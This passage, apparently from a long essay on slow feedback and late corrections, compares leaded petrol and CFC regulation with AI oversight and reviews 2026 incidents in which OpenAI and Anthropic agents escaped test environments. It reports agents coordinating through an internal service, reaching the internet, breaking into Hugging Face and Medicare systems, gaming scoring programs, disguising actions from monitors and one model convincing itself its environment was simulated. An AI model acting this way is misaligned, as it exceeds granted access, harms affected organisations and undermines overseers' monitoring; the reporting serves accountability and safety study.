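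Sterman's games were short and had small stakes, but a government may make the same mistake of forgetting corrections that are under way, even though it can hire analysts and build computer models. A legislature would do this if it tightened its AI law every year because the previous year's law had not yet shown results.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

The American chemist Thomas Midgley helped introduce two products that did slow, widespread harm. He discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and several years later he helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments took far longer to correct the use of lead:

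| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Sales began | 1923 | Early 1930s |
| Prominent scientific warning | 1925 | 1974 |
| Strong evidence of the harm | 1979 | 1987–88 |
| Early national restrictions | 1973 (US) | 1978 (US) |
| Near-complete ban | 1996 (US road vehicles), 2021 (last country to sell it for cars) | 1996 (production in developed countries) |

At a US government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. The next year, a government committee found no good reason for a ban but recommended further research. The lead and car industries funded most of that research for four decades. Their leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, maintained that the lead in ordinary people's bodies was natural and harmless.

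This was hard to disprove because nearly everyone had been exposed, which left researchers without a comparison group. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. By then the US government had already begun to reduce lead in petrol, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. Average blood lead in the United States fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980. The correction quickly helped children born later but could not undo the damage to those who had already grown up with lead.

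Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated in 1974, before anyone had detected damage, that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans four years later. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, using measurements their research station had made since the 1950s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, while aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would firmly link the Antarctic loss to chlorine. They later strengthened the treaty into a ban.

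In both cases, governments acted before they had the strongest evidence, but they acted much sooner on CFCs than on leaded petrol. Other scientists knew what to measure because of Molina and Rowland's theory, and companies could not control all the research. People feared skin cancer, which was easier to understand than a slight loss of intelligence across a whole population. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and other propellants for spray cans were already available. Motorists and refiners, by contrast, had relied on leaded petrol for 50 years before governments began to restrict it.

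The prediction was valuable because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until about 2066, even with the ban, and recovery would have taken longer if governments had waited for proof. But the 1974 theory did not predict the hole over Antarctica, so governments also needed the measurements.

Like CFCs, AI has only a few leading producers. But for gradual effects, such as a decline in people's reasoning, AI is more like leaded petrol, because researchers have no precise theory of the harm and may soon struggle to find people who do not use AI. They could measure pupils' unaided reasoning now, while there are still non-users to compare with.

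### Creating feedback sooner

Most fields get some useful feedback from trial and error, and better measurement can often provide more. A company can pay outsiders to find faults that its own staff have reason to hide, or track users for five years instead of five weeks. Better measurement helps most where harm is slow or hidden but still reversible. It helps less when nobody knows what to measure, and it cannot make a final failure survivable.

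Researchers can also experiment on weaker AI systems. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) imagines a cautious team with an AI system about as capable as a very clever person. The team has trained the system to accept correction, though imperfectly. The team controls how many copies run and how fast, reads the system's reasoning, and sets traps to see how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. The team then tries to improve the system step by step.

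Harms thinks this would be reckless and would probably fail, but he disagrees with Wentworth that it is certain to. He gives rough chances of disaster of 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the team is aiming for. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

If the same mistakes tend to cause all three problems, the chance of success could be higher, up to 30%. Neither figure is high enough to justify building such a system, but either would still allow experiments on systems too weak to do great harm.

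In a reply to Harms, Wentworth argues that training can reward a model for appearing to search its own mind for faults, but cannot directly reward the search itself. More generally, he thinks people who study a convenient proxy often misunderstand how it relates to what they want to learn about. Harms compares the team to a teacher who wants to know whether a student understands algebra. The teacher can't see inside the student's mind, but can set harder questions, look for cheating and ask for explanations, and each good answer is some evidence of understanding.

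Harms's comparison works better for abilities than for motives. A student who keeps solving new equations must have some way of solving them, but a student who dislikes algebra can still pass every test. Developers could check how well lessons from weaker models carry over by predicting how each new model will behave before they test it. A record of accurate predictions would justify some confidence in the next one, but less if the next model were the first that could escape its developers' control.

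Another approach is to study a case where the answer is known. Nobody can be sure that a model has no hidden goal, but researchers can deliberately give a model one and see whether others find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score AI answers, then had four teams investigate it without telling them what it had been trained to do. Three teams found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could use the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not.

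Auditors can practise on models in which researchers have planted a hidden goal, and learn within days which methods work. The exercise is realistic only if planted goals resemble ones that develop by accident, and a more capable model might hide its goal better. For some problems, the testable version also leaves out the most important part. Researchers can check whether an AI tutor raises exam scores much more easily than whether it helps pupils become the people they would want to be.

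None of these methods would restore power that people had already lost. If a government learned from perfect statistics that it depended on AI companies for most of its revenue, it might no longer be able to afford to restrict them.

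## How quickly AI developers noticed and corrected failures in 2026

How soon developers notice a failure matters if corrections can come too late. In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered real computer systems without permission, mostly while developers were training or testing them. The developers took between a few minutes and about three months to find out.

The table lists the main known cases in the order in which they began. A dash marks a missing date or detail.

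| Case | Event | First noticed | Those affected told | Made public | Main correction | Similar failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered outside systems in three tests | From April | Late July, by Anthropic | — | 30 July | Halted some tests and training, added live monitoring | Fourth case disclosed in September, possibly an older one |
| Google test | May | — | — | September | — | — |
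| OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August, by OpenAI | 10 September | Late September | Live alarms, immediate notice | Another hack in New South Wales |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; traced by OpenAI on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July | Stopped the test, paused some training for two weeks | Agent reached the internet on 20 September |
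| OpenAI agent reached the internet during training | 20 September | Same day, by OpenAI | — | Late September | Wider pause of 11 days | — |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in on its systems before OpenAI did. OpenAI and Anthropic found the Medicare and April cases themselves, but only because the break-in had led them to search their old records.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. According to its incident report, on 8 May it gave an agent a training task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to access the internet. Four days later, another agent left a note on an internal service asking others to upload a missing file. More agents found such notes and began using the service as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

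By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later the agents overloaded the service and it failed. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and three days after that they began breaking into Hugging Face.

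OpenAI had therefore observed the problem repeatedly and corrected part of it, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that supposedly isolated agents were cooperating. The delay may also have made the next failure worse. OpenAI had trained the internal model behind most of the attack while agents were using the first message board, so training may have rewarded the behaviour that staff had failed to stop.

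Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its data was safe. OpenAI discovered its role only after an alert on 19 July about activity in its own systems. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials that agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

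OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to fool the program that scored them. They had already worked out the answers it required, but wrongly believed it would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to get past this supposed check.

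METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or fixes. The records were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and it warned that these agents were often unreliable.

### How one break-in exposed others

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar failures of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in an outside company's test environment, which had internet access by mistake. Anthropic had told its models that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and the models may have explained away evidence that it was real. One fictional target shared its name with a real website.

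In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar quotes Anthropic's account of how one model, Mythos 5, recognised that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were not. The office notes that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. It argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

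The case involving Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, came to light in the same way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing its training records. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing a publicly listed address. OpenAI said the agent had not accessed personal health records.

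The breach went unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, and OpenAI took another 10 to 40 days to report it, depending on when in August the company found it. Better monitoring could shorten the time to discovery, but OpenAI chose to wait before reporting the breach. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to inform people even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Indian organisations had similarly learned from AI developers that models had entered their systems.

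Outsiders exposed some other failures. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the failure was in how the model used it. OpenAI publicly discussed a case involving a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company then accepted that it needed to disclose more. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws would not have covered these events.

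### What OpenAI paused and resumed

OpenAI stopped the test behind the attack on 20 July, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks and monitor more of its work. It started the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

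On 20 September, 23 days later, a research model gained limited internet access during training and used an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI noticed quickly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his claim that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but let the run continue another two hours. No court has tested this claim. If true, OpenAI took about four times the 30 minutes its own rules allowed for ruling out a false alarm.

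The 11-day pause in September was wider than the one in August. It covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models, including models not involved in the incident. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, tightened its limits on internet access, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed the paused work on 1 October.

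OpenAI explained its decision three weeks later in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a much weaker claim than saying no route existed. OpenAI deserves credit for attacking its own defences, but finding several previously unknown flaws makes it more likely that others remain.

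The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in its products, but as of 22 October they had not verified this. OpenAI had therefore resumed training largely on its own assessment of the fixes.

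### What Anthropic paused and resumed

Anthropic had started correcting its training before it knew about the April breaches. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had learned to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments. Some tasks were broken, while others rewarded cheating. It fixed these environments before using them again.

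This work did not cover tests run by other companies, where the breaches occurred. People also sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use for longer. Like OpenAI's decision on 27 June, this was a failure to act on a warning the company already had.

After the breaches, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of testing, and gave these grounds:

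- For its own tests, Anthropic had moved the riskiest ones to better-isolated systems. It had also added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.
- For outside tests, Anthropic had asked its partners to cut off internet access by default, check this before every test, confirm that each task was solvable and watch the models continuously.

Most reinforcement learning had also resumed with a similar monitor. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until Anthropic had improved the monitor. Anthropic's November delay to pretraining was a separate decision.

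Anthropic also tested its explanation of why models behave this way. It trained a model on 80 environments that it knew rewarded cheating, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out and attack other organisations' simulated systems. Anthropic ran several of its released models through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none misbehaved as badly, though this may be partly because they recognised a simulation. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training can cause such behaviour, but not that it caused the real breaches. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such misalignment, including one in which the task has no permitted solution.

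### What developers learned

These cases give advocates of learning from experience a good deal of support. Hugging Face recovered, and it said the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets. Anthropic also learned from OpenAI's mistake. It searched its own records because of OpenAI's announcement, and based some of its simulations on details OpenAI had published.

Reporting seems to have become faster too. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that live monitoring enabled OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is about 40 times faster than in the Medicare case if the 48 hours ran from the hack, but if they ran from when OpenAI found out, the hack may have gone unnoticed for much longer. If the hack happened after OpenAI made its corrections, those corrections sped up the reporting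 of such failures but did not prevent them.

Some of the damage could not be undone. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and any copies that others downloaded cannot be recalled. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's agents gained access to employees' personal data in other cases, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies the charge that it systematically neglected safety and argues that the suit singles it out for a problem that every leading developer has.

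Agents were back on the internet about a day after OpenAI resumed testing in July, and again about three weeks after it started its largest training run. In July OpenAI had closed particular routes to the internet without changing what made the agents look for new ones. It later planned to address this by changing how it trains models as well as how it confines them, but it has to make these changes while its models become more capable.

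The time developers took to notice a failure fell from months in the spring to minutes in September, but these cases are not directly comparable. Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of records from most of its tests, and only afterwards, whereas OpenAI was closely watching its training runs by September. Detection became faster where developers installed live monitoring, but this is little evidence that it became faster in tests or uses without it.

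### Cases that nobody has found

The known cases are probably a small part of the total. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may be harmless. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. If so, the public, and any governments relying on public reports, had heard of about a third of the cases OpenAI knew about.

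OpenAI is now spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 million gigabytes of data going back to November 2025, and has notified more than 100 organisations. The search will probably reveal older failures, but the records may not be fully reliable. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR detected these small disguises, but investigators can't know how many others they missed.

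Investigators could estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two separate searches, as ecologists do when they count wild animals. If OpenAI's search finds a cases, the affected organisations find b without its help, and m cases are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ ab/m.

If OpenAI found 80 cases, the organisations found 10, and 8 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100 cases, including 18 that neither had found. The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous break-ins are easier for both to find, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. Nobody can make this estimate from the public record, because OpenAI has not said how many of the organisations it notified already knew.

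A failure that causes no visible disturbance can last much longer than the break-ins did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Nothing broke during those 11 months to draw attention to the gap, although anyone who checked could have found out whether the filters were on.

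Slow, cumulative harms would be even harder to notice. Investigators can often find an unauthorised login in old records, but a developer's records of normal-looking conversations would not show a gradual decline in pupils' reasoning.
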